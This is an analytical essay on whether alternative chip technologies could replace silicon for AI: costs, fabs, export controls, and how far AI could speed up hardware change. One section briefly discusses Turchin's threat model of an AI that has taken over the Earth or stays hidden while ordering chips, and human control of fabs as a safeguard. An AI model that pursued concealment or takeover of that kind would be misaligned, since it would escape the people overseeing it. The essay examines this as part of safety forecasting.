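Running a model on a new chip requires a compiler, a program that assigns each of the model's operations to a part of the chip, chooses where to store every number, and turns the result into instructions. Engineers then tune the most common operations by hand and check that the model still gives the same answers. Companies rarely publish what this work costs, but 200 engineers at $400,000 each would cost $80 million a year. Nvidia has been adding to CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its chips, for about 20 years.

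The further new hardware departs from silicon logic, the more software has to change. MIT's nanotube processor runs standard instructions, so a larger version could use existing programs and compilers almost unchanged. Software is therefore a minor cost for nanotubes and atom-thin transistors.

Analog arrays and photonic processors can run existing models, but they introduce errors. Leroux and colleagues, for example, had to train GPT-2 further before it worked well on their simulated circuits. If the extra training takes 1 per cent of the computing used to train the original model, adapting a model that cost $500 million to train would cost $5 million. The owner would have to pay again for each new model, and possibly for each batch of chips with different errors.

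Makers of p-bit and oscillator hardware can't port an existing language model, so they have to invent one that suits the hardware and train it from scratch. This could easily cost more than designing the chip. AI coding tools make the compiler cheaper to write, but they don't remove the cost of training.

Timing is another risk. A chip takes two or three years to design and produce, so its designers have to guess which operations models will use by then. A GPU can run almost any new operation, even if slowly, but a chip that gets its efficiency from one fixed operation may arrive after the leading models have stopped using that operation.

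### What alternative-hardware companies have raised

Unconventional AI, a company with fewer than 50 employees that makes the oscillator-based image generator Un-0, raised $475 million in its first funding round in December 2025, at a valuation of $4.5 billion, according to The Next Web. That is a huge sum for a first round, but it would buy only two EUV machines for chip production. Even the company's whole valuation would pay for only about a fifth of a leading fab.

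The table compares several companies' funding with TSMC's planned capital spending for 2026, which comes to $170 million a day at the midpoint of the range.

| Company | Technology | Money raised | Equivalent TSMC spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extropic | Circuits that use noise | $14 million (first round, 2023) | 2 hours |
| Unconventional AI | Oscillators | $475 million (first round, 2025) | 3 days |
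| Lightmatter | Light, now mainly for links | $850 million (total by October 2024) | 5 days |
| PsiQuantum | Quantum computing with light | $1 billion (one round, 2025) | 6 days |

Start-ups can avoid the cost of building a fab by paying a foundry to make their designs, as most chip companies do, including Nvidia and AMD. A few hundred million dollars is enough for this, but it works only if the foundry can make the new device on its existing lines. A company whose device needs a new kind of factory has to persuade a foundry or a government to build it.

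### Why capacity decides the gain

Suppose a new chip does *g* times as much work per wafer as an ordinary one, and new chips take a share *s* of all the wafers used for AI. The old chips on the remaining wafers still do 1 − *s* of the original work, and the new ones do *s* × *g*. The total therefore grows by a factor of

1 − *s* + *s* × *g*.

| Share of wafers | Total output if *g* = 10 | Total output if *g* = 100 |
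| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

This result is more favourable to new hardware than Amdahl's law, because separate computers work side by side, whereas the unimproved parts of a single computer limit its overall speed. If *g* is 100, 1 per cent of the wafers can do as much as the other 99 per cent. When *g* is this large and *s* is small, doubling the number of new wafers adds about as much as doubling the performance of each. To get the full 100-fold gain, the industry would have to replace every silicon wafer.

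The formula counts only arithmetic. If chips from 1 per cent of the wafers did half the world's AI work, they would need about as much data from memory as all the other chips combined. Without more memory, much of the doubling would be lost.

The next table shows how the gain would build up as production of the new chips increases. In the IEA's central projection, yearly shipments of AI accelerators grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or 17 per cent a year. The table assumes that the total number of wafers grows at the same rate and that the new chips' share roughly triples every year. All figures are relative to the year before the new chips go into production.

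| Year of production | New chips' share of wafers | Ordinary chips only | With new chips, *g* = 10 | With new chips, *g* = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.2 | 4.2 | 24 |

A 10-fold device would barely change the total in the first two years. A 100-fold device would start to affect the total in the second year and would account for most of it by the fifth.

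A share of 10 per cent after five years is possible but ambitious. TSMC began volume production on its 3 nm process in late 2022. It brought in 23 per cent of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC (2025), and 33 per cent a year later. The 2 nm process reached 8 per cent of wafer revenue within a year of its start. Those ramps were faster than the one in the table, but they used proven materials and had large customers waiting. Wafers on new processes cost more, so their share of revenue is higher than their share of wafers.

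Ordinary production may grow faster than the table assumes. TSMC expects its sales to rise by 44 per cent in 2026 (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026)). Part of that growth comes from higher prices and a shift towards more expensive products. But if wafer output grew by 44 per cent a year for five years, it would increase sixfold without any new device.

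If silicon's work per wafer rises as fast as its energy efficiency recently has (2.9-fold in four years), the advantage of a new chip that does not improve would shrink from 100-fold to about 26-fold over five years. At a 10 per cent share, the chip would then multiply total output by 3.5 instead of 10.9.

The most important caveat about *g* is that developers of new hardware usually advertise energy per operation, and a chip can save energy while doing less work per wafer. Lightmatter's Envise, for example, does about a tenth as much work per transistor as an H100, and an even smaller fraction per wafer because its 12 nm transistors are larger.

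Superconducting logic might do somewhat better. A square centimetre has room for a million loops of the size assumed earlier, enough for about 1,000 multiply-accumulate units. At 30 billion cycles per second, they would complete 60 trillion operations per second, a quarter of what the same area of an H100 does with 8-bit numbers. This rough estimate assumes every unit is always busy, but it suggests a *g* below 1, even though the technology's switches use a hundredth of the energy or less before counting cooling.

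Saving energy is valuable where electricity is scarce, but it doesn't remove the need for fabs. If a new chip ran as fast as today's but used a hundredth of the power, a 100-fold increase in the world's AI computing would still take about 100 times as many chips.

### Which technologies can use existing fabs

The cost of reaching a given share of production therefore depends heavily on how much of today's industry a technology can reuse.

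| Technology | Suitable fabs | What has to be added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible CMOS, digital p-bits | Existing silicon fabs | New designs; better inductors for reversible chips |
| Analog memory arrays | Existing fabs, often several generations old | A layer of memory material |
| Photonic processors | Older fabs for the optics | Lasers and fibre packaging |
| Carbon nanotubes | Older fabs at first, leading ones later | Purified tubes and ways to align them |
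| Atom-thin transistors | Leading fabs, to be competitive | Crystal growth and transfer tools |
| Superconducting logic | Fabs with moderately fine lithography | Superconducting metals and refrigeration plants |

Chipmakers can save years by reusing machines. According to techsoda, TSMC is converting machines from its 5 nm lines in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips, which adds capacity sooner than a new building would. A new channel material could also reach volume production sooner if most of its manufacturing steps run on standard machines.

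Fab managers are cautious about admitting new materials because traces of some metals, including gold, spread easily through silicon and create defects that ruin transistors. The Fudan team's molybdenum disulfide processor uses gold gates, so a commercial fab would have to replace the gold with another metal or keep separate tools for those wafers. SkyWater has made nanotube chips on a commercial line, which suggests that fabs can accommodate some new materials.

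Photonic chips can be made in older fabs because a silicon waveguide has to be about half a micrometre wide to hold infrared light. If it is narrower, the light leaks out. The optical parts therefore gain nothing from a 3 nm process, though their edges have to be smooth. The chips that control them benefit from smaller transistors, but Lightelligence managed with 28 nm. Older fabs need no EUV machines, and many have already paid off their equipment.

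Superconducting logic needs refrigeration on an industrial scale. The processors in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts. If superconducting circuits did the same arithmetic with 1/2,000 of the energy, they would give off 35 kilowatts at 4 kelvin. CERN's Large Hadron Collider uses eight helium plants that each remove about 18 kilowatts at a similar temperature. The cluster would need two plants of that size, which together would draw about 9 megawatts. That is feasible for a large data centre, but a customer couldn't start small by adding one card to a server.

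The plants also need helium, and its supply is fragile. The IEA reports that damage to Qatar's gas facilities during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East temporarily removed about a third of world helium production. Chip factories already depend on helium for cooling and for keeping their machines clean. Refrigerators recycle most of their helium, so a superconducting computer would mainly need a large first fill, then smaller top-ups.

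### Older fabs and export controls

Advanced chip production depends on very few companies and places. Taiwan and South Korea make a large majority of the most advanced chips, and TSMC earns 79 per cent of its revenue from customers in North America. This concentration gives governments a way to restrict a rival. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory to China, and ASML has never been allowed to ship EUV machines there.

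A technology that worked well on a 28 nm or 90 nm process would weaken those controls, because Chinese companies can make such chips at home. This makes photonic computing politically attractive to China. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country's first laboratory dedicated to the technology opened at Shanghai Jiao Tong University on 11 June 2026. The university runs it with Lightelligence, which developed the PACE processor. Investors are also interested, and Lightelligence's shares rose by roughly 380 per cent on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in April.

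Photonic processors are still far from replacing restricted chips. Matching the throughput of one H100 at 8 bits would take about 240 PACE processors. Lightelligence's later processor has a matrix four times as large, which would reduce the number to about 60 if it ran at the same speed. Photonic processors also keep their data in electronic memory, so China would still need the kind of memory that the controls restrict to run large models.

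The laboratory may have a greater effect through optical links, which need the same lasers, modulators and packaging. These links would let a Chinese data centre join many weaker chips into one large machine. That approach uses more electricity than a cluster of the best chips, but it does not need the smallest transistors.

New materials can also create new dependencies. In February 2025 China began requiring export licences for indium phosphide, the usual material for the lasers in optical chips, and for some indium compounds used to deposit thin films. Western companies that moved from leading-edge silicon to photonics would rely less on TSMC and ASML and more on a mineral supply chain in which China is strong.

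### Whether AI demand can pay for it

The case for optimism is that the industry now routinely spends sums that once looked impossible. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and should rise by another 75 per cent in 2026, to about $700 billion. Bank of America expects data-centre spending of $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026). One per cent of the technology companies' 2026 spending would be $7 billion, more than enough for two pilot lines as expensive as NanoIC.

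The potential reward is also large. A device with a *g* of 10 would nearly double the computing the industry could offer if it took 10 per cent of wafers. If the extra computing were worth $300 billion to buyers, a $50 billion programme with a one-in-six chance of success would break even. Chipmakers and investors have responded to such sums before. Morningstar's *Taiwan Semiconductor Earnings* (2026) judges that spending by the large cloud companies justifies TSMC's bigger budget.

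This argument is convincing for pilot lines and even for a first fab, but weaker for replacing silicon across the industry. TSMC's capital spending for 2025 and 2026 is about $103 billion. A newcomer that wanted a tenth of that capacity would need about $10 billion every two years, more than 20 times what Unconventional AI raised. Buyers with that much money also have a safer use for it, because TSMC, ASML and the memory makers can't meet existing demand.

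The money is also not guaranteed to last. The IEA expects the technology companies' investment to absorb almost all the cash they generate in 2026, and AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. The agency warns that data-centre growth has become sensitive to investor sentiment. A technology that must run at a loss for ten years would have to keep its backers through at least one bad year in the markets.

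## Whether AI could shorten the time

People did the research behind every earlier hardware change, so the time those changes took may be a poor guide if AI does much of the research next time. AI has already sped up chip design and the programming that a new chip needs. But there is little evidence yet that it shortens the physical work of developing a new device, which took most of the time in the past.

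### Turchin's threshold

Turchin argues in a 2018 draft that an AI could introduce a new type of component only once it would "significantly outperform all human civilization", and that by then it could also master molecular nanotechnology, or building things atom by atom. In a summary table, he guesses that the new components would bring a 100-fold gain for an AI that has already taken over the Earth.

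The draft doesn't state its reasoning explicitly. The argument seems to be that a new component takes research and industry on the scale of a civilisation, that the AI would have to supply all of it, and that the AI must therefore be more capable than the civilisation.

The claim about scale is true only of the last stage, replacing silicon everywhere, which would take much of the world's chip industry. Earlier stages need less. Four universities and a foundry in Minnesota were enough to put nanotube transistors on top of a silicon chip, and a pilot line costs a few billion euros.

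An AI can shorten a task without outperforming all of humanity. It can do the task better than the engineers who do it now, or it can run as thousands of copies that each do it nearly as well.

The argument also assumes that the AI works without human companies, though the draft never states this outright. The assumption would make sense for an AI in hiding, and Turchin notes that a large order for chips could expose one. But the same draft describes companies such as Google as self-improving organisations, in which people and AI improve hardware and software together. In its summary table, Turchin guesses at a 1000-fold gain from such organisations at the stage of narrow AI, long before any AI outperforms humanity.

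OpenAI used its own models to speed up parts of the design of Jalapeño, its first chip for running language models (OpenAI, 2026). It relied on Broadcom to turn the design into a physical chip and on Celestica for boards and racks. *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (Axios, 2026) also reports that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom contributed specific knowledge. Jalapeño shows that an AI can contribute to hardware through human firms without replacing them. It doesn't show that AI can change the components, because the chip is ordinary CMOS.

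Turchin also reports S. Shegurin's comment that AI might significantly improve existing chip manufacturing or use it to make new kinds of hardware. That seems a better guess than the threshold. The strongest part of Turchin's draft is the remark that experiments are intrinsically slow because some processes in the world have fixed speeds, a problem that more intelligence doesn't remove.

### Three feedback loops

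Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models AI progress as loops and has no such threshold. In each loop, AI improves something that makes AI better, and the better AI then improves it further. An intelligence explosion occurs if a loop makes progress very fast.

In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other programs. In the chip technology loop, AI does the thinking that researchers at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML do now, so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips, and do the mining and transport.

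| Loop | Main delay | Odds that it can sustain acceleration alone | Room before physical limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to bring new technology into fabs and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years, to build fabs | 80% | 10⁵-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought puts the odds at 75 per cent for the first two loops together and 90 per cent for all three. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of the first two was strong enough alone would already be 82 per cent, so Forethought must think that the estimates tend to be right or wrong together. It calls its numbers very rough, and the odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

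A loop accelerates if each doubling of research brings more than one doubling of performance. In a hypothetical case, AIs do all the chip research, so chips that are twice as good allow twice as much research, and a new generation arrives every two years. All the research done before the start counts as one unit, and the first generation adds one more. The table shows chip performance relative to the start.

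| Doublings of performance per doubling of research | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 1,764 |

In the last row, the research total doubles to two units and the chips become four times as good. The AIs then do four units of research in the next two years, which brings the total to six units and the chips to 6² = 36 times their original performance. If each doubling of total research exactly doubles chip performance, progress stays at the same steady pace. With a smaller gain per doubling of research, each generation brings a smaller improvement than the one before.

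Forethought estimates that each past doubling of hardware research produced roughly five doublings of operations per dollar, or a 32-fold gain. That research included laboratories, equipment and test wafers, so AI wouldn't match the gain by doing more thinking alone. If thinking and physical work contributed equally, doubling only the thinking would produce roughly 2.5 doublings. Some of the past gain also came from Dennard scaling, which has ended. Forethought accepts that each doubling of research will produce fewer doublings of operations per dollar in future, but still expects more than one.

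The limit on how much further silicon can improve may matter sooner than the rate of improvement. Forethought expects about a 100-fold improvement within the current paradigm, so the chips in the last row would reach that limit during their third generation. The loop would then need a new hardware base to continue.

### Why a new base may be stuck in the slow loop

The chip technology loop assumes that existing factories can make better chips. This is nearly true for a new kind of transistor made in a silicon fab. Superconducting logic would need new refrigeration plants and a new kind of memory, so it would have to wait for construction, the slowest loop. If each generation in the table took ten years instead of two, the 36-fold gain would come in year 20 instead of year 4.

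Forethought acknowledges that some chip research takes longer than the delay it gives as its headline figure. A new Nvidia design can often go straight into production, whereas ASML has to build improved machines and fabs have to install them. Basic materials science can take much longer. Forethought argues that these slower kinds of research account for little of the progress in chips, and that AI will shorten their delays once faster kinds of progress have improved it.

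The first reply is fair for chips in general but not for a change of hardware base, where materials science is most of the problem. The second reply is more convincing. In Forethought's "rapid" scenario, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months, and the resulting AI finds much quicker ways to do everything else. If that happened, we could infer very little from the past intervals. But the AI would be enormously capable before it changed the hardware, which is close to what Turchin predicted.

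Short of that, the time wafers spend in a fab limits how much AI could speed up development. A new process that needed 24 sequential rounds of test wafers, each with three months of processing and one month of analysis and redesign, would take eight years to develop. An AI that did the analysis and redesign instantly would reduce this to six years. If it could also predict results well enough to eliminate half the rounds, development would take three years.

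AI can help most by reducing the number of experiments needed. It could also design many variations to run side by side, if somebody pays for the wafers. The final reliability tests would still take at least their usual thousand hours.

Engineers also learn much of the necessary knowledge by working together and rarely write it down. According to Forethought, hardware specialists pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, mostly outside AI companies, which makes it hard to collect as training data. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article on AI and chip design, says that real designs mostly stay inside chip companies and that rivals can't easily copy these companies' engineering experience.

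For a new hardware base, the obstacle is that the expertise does not exist yet. No company has learned to make molybdenum disulfide chips at high yield, for example, so an AI would have to learn how from new experiments, as people would.

Returns also diminish as a technology nears its limits. A new hardware base would have more room to improve than silicon, but it would start on the slow early part of its S-curve. A probability of 65 per cent seems reasonable for better silicon chips but too high for a change of hardware base, unless the new devices can be made in existing fabs.

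### A sceptical forecast from 2023

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) expected AI to make much less difference to hardware. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had researched possible successors to the transistor as a doctoral student. The estimate in the title takes in factors ranging from algorithms to wars, but the hardware forecast can be assessed separately.

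They expected operations per dollar to rise between 10- and 100-fold over 15 years. They started from Nvidia's step from the A100 to the H100, which improved operations per dollar by about 27 per cent a year. At that pace, the gain over 15 years would be about 38-fold. They gave a 50 per cent chance to a gain of about tenfold, 40 per cent to about 100-fold, and 8 per cent to 1000-fold or more.

For a new computing device, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied three probabilities:

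| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| By about 2035, somebody invents a device that beats the transistor on both cost and energy and suits mass production | 20% |
| It is more than ten times better | 5% |
| Industry can scale it up within 5 to 15 years | 30% |
| All three | 0.3% |

The estimate is low mostly because its second step requires a tenfold lead over silicon, on the grounds that a newcomer has to overcome silicon's factories, software and trained workforce. But in the same estimate, the most likely route is a chip made only for machine learning, which wouldn't need to displace silicon everywhere and so might succeed with a smaller lead. Without the tenfold requirement, the probability rises, but only to 6 per cent.

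They hardly changed their estimate to account for AI, writing that early forms of general AI would face "the same exact difficulties" as people. That is true of the months a wafer spends in the fab, but AI has since made a clear difference to circuit design.

Estimated rates of progress since 2023 are near the top of the forecast range or somewhat above it, but they are for energy efficiency rather than cost. The pace reported in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) would bring a 156-fold gain over 15 years. The rough estimate of a 2.9-fold gain in four years at a fixed number format would bring about a 54-fold gain over 15 years.

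The amount of AI work per megawatt has grown much faster. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that Nvidia's new Rubin system delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its predecessor, the GB200, when both are at a similar early stage of software development. At 27 per cent a year, that gain would take seven years. Faster memory and better software probably explain much of it, so it is weak evidence of progress in transistors.

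The forecast may therefore be roughly right about arithmetic per dollar but still underestimate how much AI that arithmetic can supply. The low odds for a new device look sound so far, because all of this progress happened in CMOS.

### What AI has shortened so far

According to *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a leading chip takes 18 to 36 months and over $400 million to reach tape-out, when the finished design goes to the fab. OpenAI reports that the Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out and believes this is a record for an advanced chip. Shan and colleagues put the time at about 16 months, counting from when OpenAI began hiring the team.

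It is hard to say how much of this speed came from AI, because the project also had a strong team, plenty of money and Broadcom's experience. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with exploring possible designs, speeding up verification and improving the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report that AI reduced the area of the matrix circuits by 10 per cent and of another type of arithmetic unit by 8 per cent.

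Manufacturing took as long as it usually does. Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, and OpenAI was still qualifying it for production in August 2026. OpenAI planned a first deployment by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the chips to arrive at the end of 2027, about 25 months after tape-out. Huxiu puts an ordinary design cycle at 18 to 24 months, so a nine-month design shortens the whole path to volume production by only a fifth to a third.

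AI agents can also design circuits with little human help. The start-up Verkor designed a simple processor this way in about 12 hours in December 2025. By the following spring, Krishna and colleagues at Verkor had a system that could handle tasks 80 times larger. Starting from a research paper on compressing a language model's memory, it designed an accelerator with more than 5,000 arithmetic units in 80 hours. The team laid the design out for an FPGA (a rewirable chip) and tested it in simulation, using only short texts. Nobody has manufactured the accelerator as a chip of its own, so the result is evidence only about design.

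*Design Conductor 2.0* also reports that the system designed an encryption circuit for an FPGA and then restructured it for a 7 nm process, because an arrangement that is fast on one is slow on the other. Krishna and colleagues say that this is routine for the system but would be laborious and error-prone for human engineers. Once nanotubes or atom-thin transistors had a reliable design kit, AI could probably move existing chip designs to them quickly. Verkor's earlier report, *Design Conductor* (2026), warns that agents must cover every step up to the finished layout, or the steps they leave out will limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). The steps after the layout limit it in the same way.

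Analog AI hardware needs many analog circuits, especially converters, and these have traditionally needed more handcrafting than digital ones. The method in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) also shortens only the design stage. A person sets the specification and AI agents do the rest. The agents took about 19 hours to bring one circuit, adapted from an older design, to its final checks, and about 52 hours for another that started from a specification alone.

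Chip companies may soon use such agents routinely. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that Synopsys, a leading maker of chip design software, plans to make seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026.

Programming a new chip has also become faster, which matters because the software already written for silicon is one of the main reasons it is hard to replace. OpenAI used AI to get three publicly available models running well on Jalapeño within two months, though they were not in its original production plan for the chip. For selected parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. AI would also speed up programming for a nanotube or photonic chip.

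Simulation could reduce the number of experiments rather than the time spent on design. Mamaluy and colleagues want to start from the electrical behaviour that a circuit needs and work back to a device. They look for the design whose behaviour, as predicted by a simulator, is closest to that target. Each full simulation is slow, so they propose training a machine-learning model to imitate the simulator, searching with the model, and checking the best candidates with the simulator.

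In one case, Mamaluy and colleagues' simulator predicted a result before an experiment confirmed it, but they report no time saved in developing a device. Their method calculates how electrons move through a finished device, whereas the low yields of atom-thin chips come largely from how the material grows and how the fab handles it. Simulating those processes well enough to skip rounds of test wafers would save much more time.

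AI has helped to find and make new materials, but so far this has had little effect on chips. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called A-Lab reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, although other chemists disputed whether any of them was new. This kind of laboratory makes small samples of powder faster. Researchers have known about nanotubes and molybdenum disulfide for decades, but they still need a way to cover whole wafers with these materials and leave almost no defects. An automated laboratory could help by testing many growth recipes at once, looking for improvements like the Chinese team's experimental finding that adding oxygen improved its crystals. The best recipe would still have to work in a fab.

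For now, AI mostly helps silicon, because design agents need accurate models of a manufacturing process and only established processes have them. The financial incentive also favours silicon, since Huxiu estimates that chip design costs over $80 billion a year in labour, nearly all of it for conventional chips. Faster progress in silicon could delay a change of hardware base. In the earlier example, a newcomer that starts ten times less efficient than silicon needs about 12 years to catch up. It would need 20 years if AI shortened silicon's doubling time from 2.6 years to two without speeding up the newcomer, and six if AI made both improve twice as fast.

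### What this means for AI forecasts

A slow hardware change would have little effect on forecasts for the next five years, because computing power is already growing fast. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate it would grow about 98-fold in five years without a new hardware base. Putting a device with 100 times the output on 10 per cent of wafers would raise total output 11-fold, which present growth would achieve in a little over two and a half years.

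Observers would also see a slow change coming. A new hardware base needs pilot lines, design kits, unusual materials and years of test wafers, and companies usually announce these to attract customers and investors. Even a private project is hard to hide for long once it reaches volume production. OpenAI announced Jalapeño seven months after tape-out, about a year and a half before most of the chips are due. Turchin proposes keeping human control over fabs and their orders as a safety measure. This would work better the slower and more expensive the change is.

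A fast change in hardware would make estimates based on counts of present chips too low. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database that uses financial reports and company disclosures to estimate the world's AI computing power. If a new device gave 100 times the computing power per wafer and was made on 1 per cent of wafers, it would do about half of the world's AI computing, so a count that missed it would be about half the true figure. Estimates based on electricity use would also be too low if the new chips were very efficient. Governments that limit exports or set safety rules by counting known chips would have the same problem.

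The pace would also affect which countries gain. Forethought expects an explosion in software alone to favour the United States, which has most of the AI chips. An explosion that depended on chip technology would give more influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that depended on building factories could favour China and the Gulf states.

An early sign of a fast change would be a new material's design kit going from version 0.1 to version 1.0 in a year or two. That would mean AI, or something else, had greatly reduced the number of test rounds. Quicker circuit design can't get a kit to version 1.0 that soon, because the kit's models have to match measured wafers.
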